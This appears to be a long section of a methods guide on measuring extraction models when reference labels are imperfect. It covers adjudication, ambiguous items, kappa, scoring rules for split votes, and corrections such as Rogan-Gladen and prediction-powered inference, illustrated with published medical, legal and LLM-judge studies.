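An evaluator can also review the disagreements and report the findings without changing the scores. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 100 neurology notes. The model decided which of 17 kinds of symptom, such as weakness or falls, were present in each note. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist had labelled the same notes, and the neurologist settled the 165 labels on which they differed.

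GPT-5.2 had 83 apparent false positives and 22 false negatives. The researchers went through the 83 with the passages that the model had quoted as evidence:

| What the review found | Labels |
|---|---|
| Probably right, and missing from the reference | 45 |
| Misread a negative statement or a resolved symptom | 16 |
| Inferred too much from weak evidence | 12 |
| Treated a past problem as current | 6 |
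| Inferred a symptom from a medication | 4 |

They found no clear case of an invented symptom. Accepting the 45 labels would have raised the model's precision over all the notes from about 76% to 89%, but they kept the original reference and said only that the measured precision may be too low.

Their restraint was justified for two further reasons. They hadn't reviewed the 22 false negatives, because the model quotes no evidence for a symptom it marks absent. They also hadn't reviewed the apparent false positives of the other systems in the comparison, which included a small Llama model and three programs that look up medical terms. Some of those were probably valid too, so correcting the reference only where GPT-5.2 had found something would have unfairly raised its score relative to theirs.

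Hier and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their human scores. The neurologist helped decide the reference answers and was then scored against them, averaging an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.78 for the student. Some of that lead may come from expertise, but the neurologist was judging their own answers when the two disagreed.

### Asking a model to do the checking

Reading agreed items is slow, so researchers may want to give the work to another model. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by planting errors. In late 2024, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents about health and spatial planning, along with data that a person had extracted from them, and asked it to review the extraction. It described the data as accurate and suggested 53 changes, of which 12 were potentially useful.

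They then deliberately altered the data and asked Claude again. It caught 2 of the 39 planted errors, a wrong publication date and a random sentence. It missed two swapped columns, as well as swapped rows that put findings beside the wrong document. These swaps left wrong text in 40 cells, but Claude said the cells were correct and cited page numbers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and it handled five documents at a time with one general prompt. A current model that checks one value at a time would very likely catch far more errors. But an evaluator can't confirm this from the reviewer's answers alone, because a careless check can also end in "correct". An evaluator can measure the share of errors the reviewer catches by planting a few dozen among the items, including values copied from the wrong row or column. The same test works for human reviewers.

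### Checking the agreed items too

The remedy is to re-check some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. The FDA guidance describes applying the best available method either to a random sample of all items or to all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving the disagreements alone, even with a perfect third test.

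The Hopkins notes show how much reading this might take. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of agreed negatives and finds no missed cases.

| Agreed negatives re-read, out of 978 | Time at 2.5 minutes each | What a clean result makes unlikely | Model's sensitivity would then be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 11 hours | 10 or more hidden cases | about 89% |
| 515 | 21 hours | 4 or more hidden cases | about 95% |

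"Unlikely" means that if there were that many hidden cases, a sample of this size would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. Showing that sensitivity is at least 95% would add nearly half to the roughly 44 hours the assistants spent reading all the notes. Verifying rare fields takes a lot of reading because almost every note the reviewer opens is a true negative.

If the reviewer re-reads 255 of the 978 notes, each missed case they find represents about 3.8 in the full set. Finding two would therefore imply about eight missed cases in all and a sensitivity of about 90%. Adding only those two to the table, as if the reviewer had read all 978 notes, would give 96%. The FDA warns about this mistake and notes that the correct calculation can be complicated. The next sections cover disputed answers and methods for combining a small verified sample with a large unverified one.

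A reviewer can save time by reading more of the notes that are likely to be mislabeled, as long as the calculation allows for the uneven sampling. Good candidates include notes on which two annotators first disagreed and notes whose labels seem to conflict with a separate record. At the Maryland hospitals, for example, the admission records listed a care home for five patients whose notes the human readers had marked as negative. Those notes would be sensible to check first, though some may not mention the care home, in which case the label is correct.

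Reviewers should be blind to the source of the answers. The simplest way is to mix agreements and disagreements in one list, give the reviewer only the document and the written definition of the field, and have them record their own answer. The evaluator then compares it with the reference and the model's answer. If the list contained only disagreements, the reviewer would know that somebody had already contradicted the reference. Hiding the model's explanations slows the review, since Goodman and colleagues found its short summaries much faster to read than the notes. A team could use the explanations to clean up its data and review the scored items blind.

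An evaluator who has no time to check agreed items can still re-check the disagreements and report the results without changing the original score, as the makers of some medical tests do. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports on a test for microbes in fluid from infected joints. When the test and the reference method disagreed on a sample and enough fluid was left, the evaluators ran additional, independent tests. They published the results but didn't use them to recalculate the test's performance.

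## Items with more than one defensible answer

Rereading a document settles a disagreement only if the text supports one answer over the other. If an invoice is dated 14 March and an annotator recorded 14 May, rereading the invoice will show the annotator's error. But Goh and Mueller's insurance dataset includes a one-year policy that starts on 25 September 2024. One careful reader may say that it expires on 24 September 2025 and another on 25 September, and rereading the policy would not show either to be wrong.

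An item is ambiguous if careful readers following the same instructions still disagree on the answer. Checking the reference answers more carefully removes errors, but on an ambiguous item it only replaces one reader's choice with another's. Some ambiguity comes from vague field definitions, like those that led to the inconsistent labels in the financial benchmark, and some comes from the documents themselves.

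### How much disagreement is error

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of a short text and a statement, deciding whether the statement was true, false or undetermined given the text. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later, each of them judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

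| Labels kept | Different labels | Labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own authors still accepted them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators themselves judged about 15% of the labels to be errors. One text gave a newspaper price "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and an annotator had marked it as proving that the price could reach $5. Nobody later defended that label, including the annotator who chose it. But after the annotators withdrew their errors, the average item still had 1.5 labels that somebody defended.

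The 500 items came from texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary extraction fields should have far fewer valid alternatives. Some of the rise in agreement is automatic, because a deleted label can no longer conflict with another. The procedure took each annotator about 41 hours, but an extraction team could save most of that time by applying the procedure only to items on which its annotators disagree.

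### Cohen's kappa

Evaluators often summarize the agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches they would get by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 contracts and record whether each one restricts competition.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 15 | 15 |
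| First annotator: no | 5 | 65 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of 100 contracts. The first answers yes 30% of the time and the second 20%, so if they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes on 6% of contracts and both say no on 56%. Chance agreement is therefore 62%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47.

Kappa can be low even when annotators nearly always agree. If two annotators each mark 3 of 100 contracts and only one contract is in both sets, they agree on 96 contracts, but kappa is 0.31. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a study of extraction from court rulings, used a different coefficient for its quality ratings because most items had received the same rating. For a field with many possible values, such as an invoice number, chance agreement is almost zero, so kappa is almost equal to the share of items that match.

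Kappa also doesn't show why annotators differ. A kappa of 0.47 can result from careless annotators or from a question so vague that even careful annotators disagree.

### Agreement as a ceiling

A model that makes fewer errors than two annotators can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. If two experts match on 82% of items, such a model could match either of them on more than 82%. Many researchers nevertheless treat the agreement between two annotators as the highest score a model can reach, which is reasonable for a model that behaves like one more annotator. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in widely cited papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

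The table shows the expected agreement with two possible references, assuming each annotator is right on 90% of yes/no items and annotators' errors are independent.

| Reference | Another annotator scores | A perfect model scores |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 82% | 90% |
| Majority vote of three annotators | 88% | 97% |

Voting and good adjudication both make the reference more accurate, which raises the score a perfect model would get. If adjudication corrected every error, that model would score 100%, even though the original annotators agreed on only 82% of items.

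Richie and colleagues tested whether a model can score higher than the agreement between annotators, using simulated annotators who followed the same rule but applied it with a lot of random variation. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who had an F1 of 0.58 against each other. The model had learned the rule and applied it consistently. In further simulations, the annotators also used information that the model lacked, and if that information mattered enough, the model scored lower than their agreement. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores higher than the agreement between annotators.

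*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement between annotators to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator. If annotators are about equally accurate and tend to be right on the same items, their accuracy can't be much above the square root of their agreement rate. For 82% agreement, the limit is about 90.6%. The model's true accuracy is taken to be at least its score against the majority vote, so a model that scores 95% has beaten the average annotator. This holds only if, on items where the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the vote's wrong answer. Model B in the earlier example breaks that condition because it repeated 40 of the reference's 50 errors, and it would pass the test with an inflated score.

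The test also assumes that each item has one right answer. Suppose 60% of careful readers would say that a certain kind of clause restricts competition and 40% would say it doesn't. Two readers chosen at random agree on 52% of such clauses (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the more popular answer matches a random reader on 60%, eight points above the agreement between people. No model can do better than 60%, and the extra eight points show only that the model predicts the majority's opinion well.

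Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that such items can make a weak system look like an expert. On 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, they scored three other radiologists and several models against the majority vote. The table gives the F1 scores for detecting support devices, such as tubes.

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
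|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The radiologists were much better than the model on images where the panel was unanimous and slightly worse where it was split. An evaluator using a test set of mostly split images would conclude that the model was as good as the radiologists. The paper reports an even larger contrast for enlarged hearts, but only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed that condition, too few for a reliable F1. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each level of agreement whenever the experts don't score highly.

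Treating an adjudicator as one more expert is right for ambiguous items, because a different adjudicator might choose a different answer. It is too pessimistic for errors. If the source says 14 March and the reference answer says 14 May, any competent adjudicator would correct it.

### Scoring a two-to-one split

Suppose three annotators list the exclusivity clauses in a contract. One clause requires a distributor "not ordinarily" to stock competing pumps. Two annotators list it, and the third leaves it out because the wording allows exceptions. The table gives a model's credit under six scoring rules.

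| Scoring rule | Model lists the clause | Model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Set of accepted answers | 1 | 1 |
| Union: the reference includes whatever any annotator listed | 1 | 0 |
| Intersection: it includes only what all of them listed | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusion | not scored | not scored |
| Proportional credit | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Majority vote matches the union here because two annotators listed the clause. If only one had, it would match the intersection.

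Majority vote is simple and produces one answer per item, but it gives no credit for a defensible minority reading. Accepting every annotator's answer avoids this problem and works well for fields with many possible values. For the insurance policy, both 24 and 25 September would pass and 26 September would fail. On a yes/no question where annotators disagree, however, any answer would pass. This method also counts annotators' mistakes as correct answers, so the evaluator has to remove errors first, for instance by asking annotators whether they still stand by their answers.

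For fields that hold lists, the reference can be the union or the intersection of the defensible answers. The union makes the reference longer, which usually lowers a model's recall, while the intersection makes it shorter, which can turn a defensible extraction into a false positive. Excluding the ambiguous items favors neither reading, but the remaining items are easier, so the score describes a simpler task.

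Proportional credit, which scores an answer by the share of annotators who gave it, keeps the most information. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 900 of 1,000 items and split two to one on the other 100. A model that gets every unanimous item right scores 96.7% if it always gives the majority answer on the split items and 93.3% if it always gives the minority answer. Under majority vote, those scores would be 100% and 90%. Because no model can score above 96.7% in this example with proportional credit, evaluators need to report the maximum next to the score.

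With proportional credit, choosing the less popular answer loses a third of a mark on a split item and a full mark on a unanimous one. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) builds a metric that likewise penalizes errors more on items with high consensus. It contrasts this with "soft" accuracy, which rewards a model when the spread of its answers resembles the spread of the annotators' answers. However, an extraction system usually has to return one value.

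Three votes are also a poor guide to what annotators in general would say. A two-to-one split could easily occur whether 50% or 90% of qualified readers would list the clause. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using skin conditions for which each doctor listed possible diagnoses. They generated many sets of probabilities that fit the doctors' answers, scored the model under each set, and reported the average and the spread. They found that scoring against a single label severely overestimated performance and that the figures could change by several percentage points.

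Elangovan and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that scores on uncertain items can be deceptively low. Both errors can occur under majority vote. It gives a model full marks for an answer that a third of the experts rejected, which overstates how certain the answer is, and zero for an answer that a third of them would defend, which understates the competence of whoever gave it.

The rule for combining annotators' answers matters little when they rarely disagree. *STABLEVAL* (2026) models how each annotator behaves instead of counting all votes equally, and it gave nearly the same results as other methods when consensus was high. The paper recommends going beyond majority vote when disagreement is substantial.

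Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether one reviewer or both must approve an answer. Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, asked GPT-4o 26 checklist questions about each of 110 papers. Two people then rated each of its 2,860 answers. Despite more than five hours of training, their agreement on individual questions was low, with kappa ranging from −0.07 to 0.43. The researchers kept both ratings instead of forcing a consensus. GPT-4o's accuracy is 94.7% if one reviewer's approval is enough and 77.6% if both must approve. (The paper gives 72.3% instead of 77.6% because it counts only answers that also had adequate supporting evidence.) Both reviewers could see GPT-4o's answers as they judged them, so even 77.6% may be too high.

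### Legal issues in tax judgments

Piccioli and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues and citations from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments. A legal issue here is a question that the judge explicitly decides and gives reasons for, such as whether a snail farm that isn't yet productive can deduct the tax on a tractor. To test the results, two experts in tax law annotated 50 judgments. Both experts annotated 20 of these, and they split the other 30.

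The two experts discussed 10 other judgments together, annotated 10 more independently, and used their remaining differences to finish the guidelines. Even after this preparation, one found 47 issues in the 20 judgments they both annotated, and the other found 37. All 37 were among the 47, so the experts differed only on whether ten further questions counted as separate issues. Their F1 against each other was 88.1% for issues and 97.1% for citations, which leave much less room for interpretation.

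The model extracted 78 issues from the 50 judgments, and the experts accepted 74 of them.

| Reference for legal issues | Issues in the reference | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the two experts | 98 | 94.9% | 75.5% |
| Intersection of the two experts | 88 | 94.9% | 84.1% |

These recall figures are for legal issues; recall for citations was 75.0% with either reference. The ten disputed issues explain the whole gap of almost nine points, which would probably be wider if both experts had read every judgment. On the 20 judgments both read, the model found 60% of the issues on the longer list and 76% of those on the shorter one. A few judgments with many issues also lowered the pooled figures. Averaging recall over judgments gives 89.1% for the union and 92.0% for the intersection.

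Some of the missing recall comes from a difference in instructions rather than from ambiguity. The prompt asked the model for the main issues, "typically one or two", while the guidelines asked the experts for every issue that met the definition.

Piccioli and colleagues call the experts' agreement on issues the "natural ceiling" for the model. This agreement is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, because a model that divided judgments exactly as one expert did would score 100% against that expert.

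### The knee X-ray experiment

How a study treats indeterminate items can also change whether it finds an effect, as happened in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026). In that study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier, four weeks apart.

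The students' accuracy rose significantly with AI help, from 60.4% to 65.3%, when their answers were scored against the labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. A new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing those labels and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, which was not significant in the main analysis.

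The table shows the result under each way of handling the images. An odds ratio above 1 means students did better with AI help. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect.

| Reference | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| New panel, indeterminate images excluded | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| New panel, indeterminate images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
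| New panel, indeterminate images counted as arthritis | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| Old labels on the 27 determinate images | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |

Dropping the 23 indeterminate images mattered more than relabelling the other 27, since the old labels also gave no significant gain on those 27 (last row). Scored against the old labels, seeing the classifier's answer raised students' accuracy by 7.7 points on the indeterminate images and 2.5 points on the others. The classifier had learned from the same repository's labels, so on doubtful images it probably steered students towards the repository's conventions.

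The experiment doesn't show that AI help was useless, because 27 images is a small set and a second statistical test on them found a significant gain (p = 0.037). The higher accuracy on the new labels also means little, since 21 of the 27 images showed arthritis and a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

Baltay and colleagues describe their panel as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement", and this caution is justified. Before the panel discussed the images, its kappa on the five-grade scale was only 0.18. Its members also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may have had a lower threshold for seeing disease. The conclusion changed between the two expert references, and the experiment can't establish which of them is closer to the truth.

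### Keep the disagreement or improve the definition

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticizes the usual practice of minimizing disagreement among annotators, because it assumes that every item has a single true answer. Plank and others want researchers to preserve the variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on a single majority label forces a model to express false confidence on cases that divide people. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores models separately on items where annotators agreed and items where they didn't. It focuses mainly on subjective material such as hate speech, where a majority label can erase a legitimate minority view.

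The opposing argument is stronger for data extraction than for hate speech. A company that stores insurance policies needs one expiry date for each, not a distribution of opinions. If it defines the field as the last day on which the insurer would cover a loss, most of the disagreement about 24 and 25 September should disappear. Goh and Mueller took this approach when they cleaned their financial benchmark.

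Definitions don't always produce agreement, though. The two tax experts were still ten issues apart after guidelines and practice, and Dun's reviewers had very low kappas even after training. A definition can also make annotators agree on something wrong. If the instructions tell everyone to add exactly one year to the start date, they will all record 25 September, and kappa will be perfect even if cover ends the night before. The model needs the same definition in its prompt, or it will lose marks for not following a convention that only the annotators were given.

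For most extraction fields, it makes sense to improve the definition first, then keep any disagreement that remains. An evaluator can test a new definition by having two annotators apply it independently to fresh documents. If they still disagree about as often as before, and each stands by their answer after a second look, the cause is probably the documents or the judgement involved, and further rewording is unlikely to help.

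Evaluators should store each annotator's original answer as well as the final one, because a single label doesn't show a two-to-one split. They can then score disputed items separately and compare models under several scoring rules. If one model leads under the union of the annotators' answers and another under the intersection, the better choice depends on whether the user would rather discard extra clauses or risk missing one.

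## Estimating accuracy with an imperfect reference

Clear definitions and careful adjudication remove many errors from a reference set, but rarely all of them. An evaluator can still estimate a model's true accuracy by using information about the remaining errors, which may come from a known error rate for the reference, a small sample of carefully verified items, or several imperfect references from different sources.

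### Correcting for a known error rate

If a field has many possible values and the model's errors are independent of the reference's, the observed score is close to a·r, where a is the model's true accuracy and r is the reference's. Dividing the score by r therefore gives an estimate of a. If a model matches the reference on 90% of invoice numbers and an audit found the reference right on 95%, the model's true accuracy is about 94.7%. If the reference is right on only 92%, the estimate is 97.8%.

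Yes/no fields need a longer calculation. In the law firm's 1,000 contracts, the model found 98% of the exclusivity clauses, but its observed sensitivity against the paralegal's labels was only 81.1%. Let P11 be the share of documents that both the model and the reference mark as positive. Let m now stand for the share that the model marks, and q for the share that the reference marks. The evaluator can count all three. As before, if the errors are independent,

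q = p·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)

m = p·SeM + (1 − p)(1 − SpM)

P11 = p·SeM·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpM)(1 − SpR)

Multiplying m by (1 − SpR) and subtracting the result from P11 leaves p·SeM·(SeR + SpR − 1). Subtracting (1 − SpR) from q leaves p·(SeR + SpR − 1). Dividing one by the other gives the model's true sensitivity:

SeM = (P11 − m(1 − SpR)) / (q − (1 − SpR))

In the contract example, P11 is 0.0442, m is 0.0585, q is 0.0545 and the paralegal's false positive rate is 0.01. The formula gives 0.0436 / 0.0445, or 0.98, which is correct.

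The paralegal's sensitivity cancels out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many clauses the paralegal missed. The corresponding formula for the model's specificity uses only the reference's sensitivity. True precision is calculated from both rates as (observed precision − (1 − SpR)) / (SeR + SpR − 1), which turns the observed 75.5% into 83.8%.

The weakness is that the result depends heavily on the paralegal's specificity, which the evaluator rarely knows well. The table uses the same counts throughout and changes only the assumed specificity.

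| Assumed specificity of the reference | Corrected sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 |
| 99.5% | 0.89 |
| 99% (the true value) | 0.98 |
| 98% | 1.25 |

A sensitivity of 1.25 is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. If the paralegal wrongly marked 2% of clause-free contracts, independently of the model, the paralegal should have marked at least about 19 of the roughly 941 contracts that the model left unmarked. The paralegal marked only 10 of them, or 1.1%. Wrong assumptions can also produce a plausible estimate.

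Measuring the paralegal's specificity takes a lot of work. Suppose the firm re-read 400 contracts without the clause and found that the paralegal had wrongly marked the clause as present in four. The estimated false positive rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.5%. Across that interval, the corrected sensitivity ranges from 0.87 to above 1.

### How the correction behaves in practice

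*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tests this formula on simulated patients. It credits the formula to Staquet and colleagues and shows that an older one by Gart and Buck is equivalent. When errors were independent and 30% of patients had the disease, the corrected values were close to the truth, whether the new test was better or worse than the reference. The paper recommends using more than 200 patients if the new test may be better than the reference.

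The formula could give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. At 1% and 2% prevalence, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions, because the denominator came close to zero in some samples. Many extraction fields record findings that are this rare. The formula also failed when the test and the reference shared errors, because it assumes they don't.

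Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also report that the Staquet formula did much better than a correction by Brenner. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, suspects that they misread Brenner, whose equations calculate observed accuracy from true accuracy. Sherwin seems to be right, since the equation they used has the same form as the formula for observed sensitivity, so putting an observed figure into it applies the bias a second time. In one of their clinical examples, a cytology test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV had a sensitivity of 65% against biopsy. Their version of Brenner's correction lowered it to 50%, while the Staquet formula raised it to 89%.

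The 89% has a 95% interval of 79% to 95%, but that interval was calculated as if the biopsy's specificity were exactly 91%. The same counts would give a corrected sensitivity of 75% if the specificity were 95%, and above 100% if it were 88%.

Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, tried a range of error rates instead of choosing one. They tested stroke-detection software on 1,419 head CT scans from a hospital in Bulgaria. The reference was the radiologists' consensus, with follow-up scans and the patient's later course where available. The software found 119 of the 201 ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) in the reference, or 59.2%, and flagged only two scans that were negative in the reference.

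They combined three values for the reference's sensitivity with three for its specificity. All six combinations with a reference sensitivity of 95% or 97% were impossible. With a reference sensitivity of 99%, the software's corrected sensitivity was 59.6% if the reference's specificity was 99.9%, and 72.8% if it was 97%. They also drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates from ranges they thought realistic, and only 15 were compatible with the data.

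Halil and colleagues conclude that the reference must have found more than about 98% of the strokes, but this follows only if the errors are independent. That is hard to believe here because the software flags strokes it rates with high confidence, and radiologists are likely to see those too. A reference that missed many faint strokes could therefore produce the same counts. In that case, the software would probably have missed most of those strokes as well, so its true sensitivity would be below 59% and the correction would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Follow-up scans must have caught some of the faint strokes, but not every patient had one.

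The same doubt applies to an example in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*. Experts read EEG recordings without the patient's details, and the reference was other experts' readings of the same recordings with those details. The corrected specificity was 64% assuming a perfect reference, and 81% assuming the reference had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. But both groups read the same recordings, so a confusing recording could mislead both, just as a confusing page could mislead both a model and an annotator.

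### Adding a verified sample

An evaluator who can verify some items doesn't need to assume anything about how the model's errors overlap with the reference's. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the error of an easily obtained score on a small verified sample, then uses that error to correct the score on a large set.

Suppose a team scores 10,000 extracted values against an imperfect reference, and 90% match. Reviewers then carefully verify another 400 values, drawn at random from the same batch. Of these, 90.5% match the imperfect reference and 95.5% are correct, so the match rate is five points below the true accuracy. Adding five points to the 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 95%.

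estimate = cheap score on the large set + (true accuracy − cheap score) on the verified sample

The correction can raise or lower a score. For model B in the earlier example, a verified sample would show that its score of 98% was about three points too high.

PPI can nevertheless be less precise than ignoring the cheap reference altogether. Suppose the cheap score and the verified verdict differ on 7% of the 400 values, or 28. The model was right on 24 that the cheap reference marked wrong, and wrong on 4 that it marked right. The variance of the estimate has one part from each set:

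(0.07 − 0.05²) / 400 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000

Taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The verified sample alone gives 95.5% with a standard error of √(0.955 × 0.045 / 400), or 1.0 point. Adding the 10,000 scores from the imperfect reference makes the estimate less precise, because that reference misjudges 7% of the outputs while the model gets only 4.5% wrong. As a rough rule, plain PPI helps only if the reference misjudges outputs less often than the model gets them wrong. This will often not be true for the strongest models.

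### Weighting the cheap score

The remedy is to use only part of the information in the cheap score. The weighted version, called PPI++, starts from the verified sample and adjusts it:

estimate = true accuracy on the verified sample + w × (cheap score on the large set − cheap score on the verified sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the imperfect reference, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight depends on how well scores against the imperfect reference predict the truth. Of the 362 verified values scored as right against the imperfect reference, 358 (98.9%) were right. Of the 38 scored as wrong, 24 (63.2%) were right. The best weight is the difference between these two shares, 0.36, reduced to 0.34 because the large set is finite. With this weight, the estimated accuracy is 95.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

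Applying the two shares to the large set gives nearly the same answer. If 98.9% of the 90% marked right are actually right, and so are 63.2% of the 10% marked wrong, the accuracy is again 95.3%. The scores from the imperfect reference are worth about as much as verifying 130 more items, which may or may not justify the effort of preparing 10,000 reference answers.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

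A verified sample can also supply error rates for a correction formula. Rogan and Gladen published one in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a model's accuracy it becomes

a = (observed score − share of wrong outputs accepted) / (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here "accepted" means that the cheap reference marks the output as right. The formula is the earlier one for a language model judge, solved for a. In the example, the cheap reference accepted 358 of the 382 right outputs (93.7%) and 4 of the 18 wrong ones (22.2%), so a is (0.90 − 0.222) / (0.937 − 0.222), or 94.8%.

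The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the reference separates right outputs from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect reference and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. In this example, J is 0.715, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the share of wrong outputs that the reference accepts was estimated from only 18 values.

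| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reference alone | 90.0% | 0.3 points, but biased |
| Verified sample alone | 95.5% | 1.0 |
| Plain PPI | 95.0% | 1.3 |
| Weighted PPI | 95.3% | 0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 94.8% | 1.8 |

### What the 2026 comparisons found

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the ranking of the last three rows holds generally. With large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the cheap scorer is perfect. For right-or-wrong scores, PPI with the best weighting is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The researchers simulated scoring 2,000 items with a judge that was right 60% to 80% of the time and verifying 20 to 200 of them. Weighted PPI gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. With the worst judge, the Rogan-Gladen intervals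 were about ten times as wide as the weighted PPI intervals.

The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes in 414 to 494 contests between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the verified sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with weighted PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

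Chen and colleagues conclude that weighted PPI offers the best balance, but this holds only among the methods that use the judge. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of only about 23 to 26 points. The judges' predictions were too weak to help, and choosing a weight from so few votes may have added noise.

If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an evaluator using the Rogan-Gladen correction can measure them once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can badly distort a comparison when the rates differ between models, because the difference is multiplied by 1/J, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

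Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) and did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method, biology questions | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
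|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared Rogan-Gladen correction made a wrong result more extreme, and its interval excluded the true value. Weighted PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value. PPI is unbiased when the verified items are a random sample, so the verified questions probably happened to differ from the test questions. On mathematics, where the judge was much better, the models were practically tied. Weighted PPI estimated a difference of −0.9 points, while the shared correction estimated −8.9 points, with an interval that again excluded the true value.

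The same thing can happen in extraction, as with models A and B from the earlier example. The reference accepts 95% of A's right outputs and 5% of its wrong ones. Applying A's rates to B's observed score of 98% gives an estimated accuracy of 103%. The rates are wrong for B because the reference accepts 80% of B's wrong outputs, the ones where B and the reference made the same mistake.

Fiedler counts separate samples as doubling the labelling cost, because people have to judge each model's answers. Extraction usually needs less labelling, because once a reviewer has established that an invoice total is 1,200.00, the evaluator can score every model's output on that item. The evaluator should reuse the verified answers but measure the imperfect reference's errors separately for each model.

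When only a few dozen items are verified, estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the verified sample supports. In tests on detecting toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as weighted PPI. A version that treats items separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

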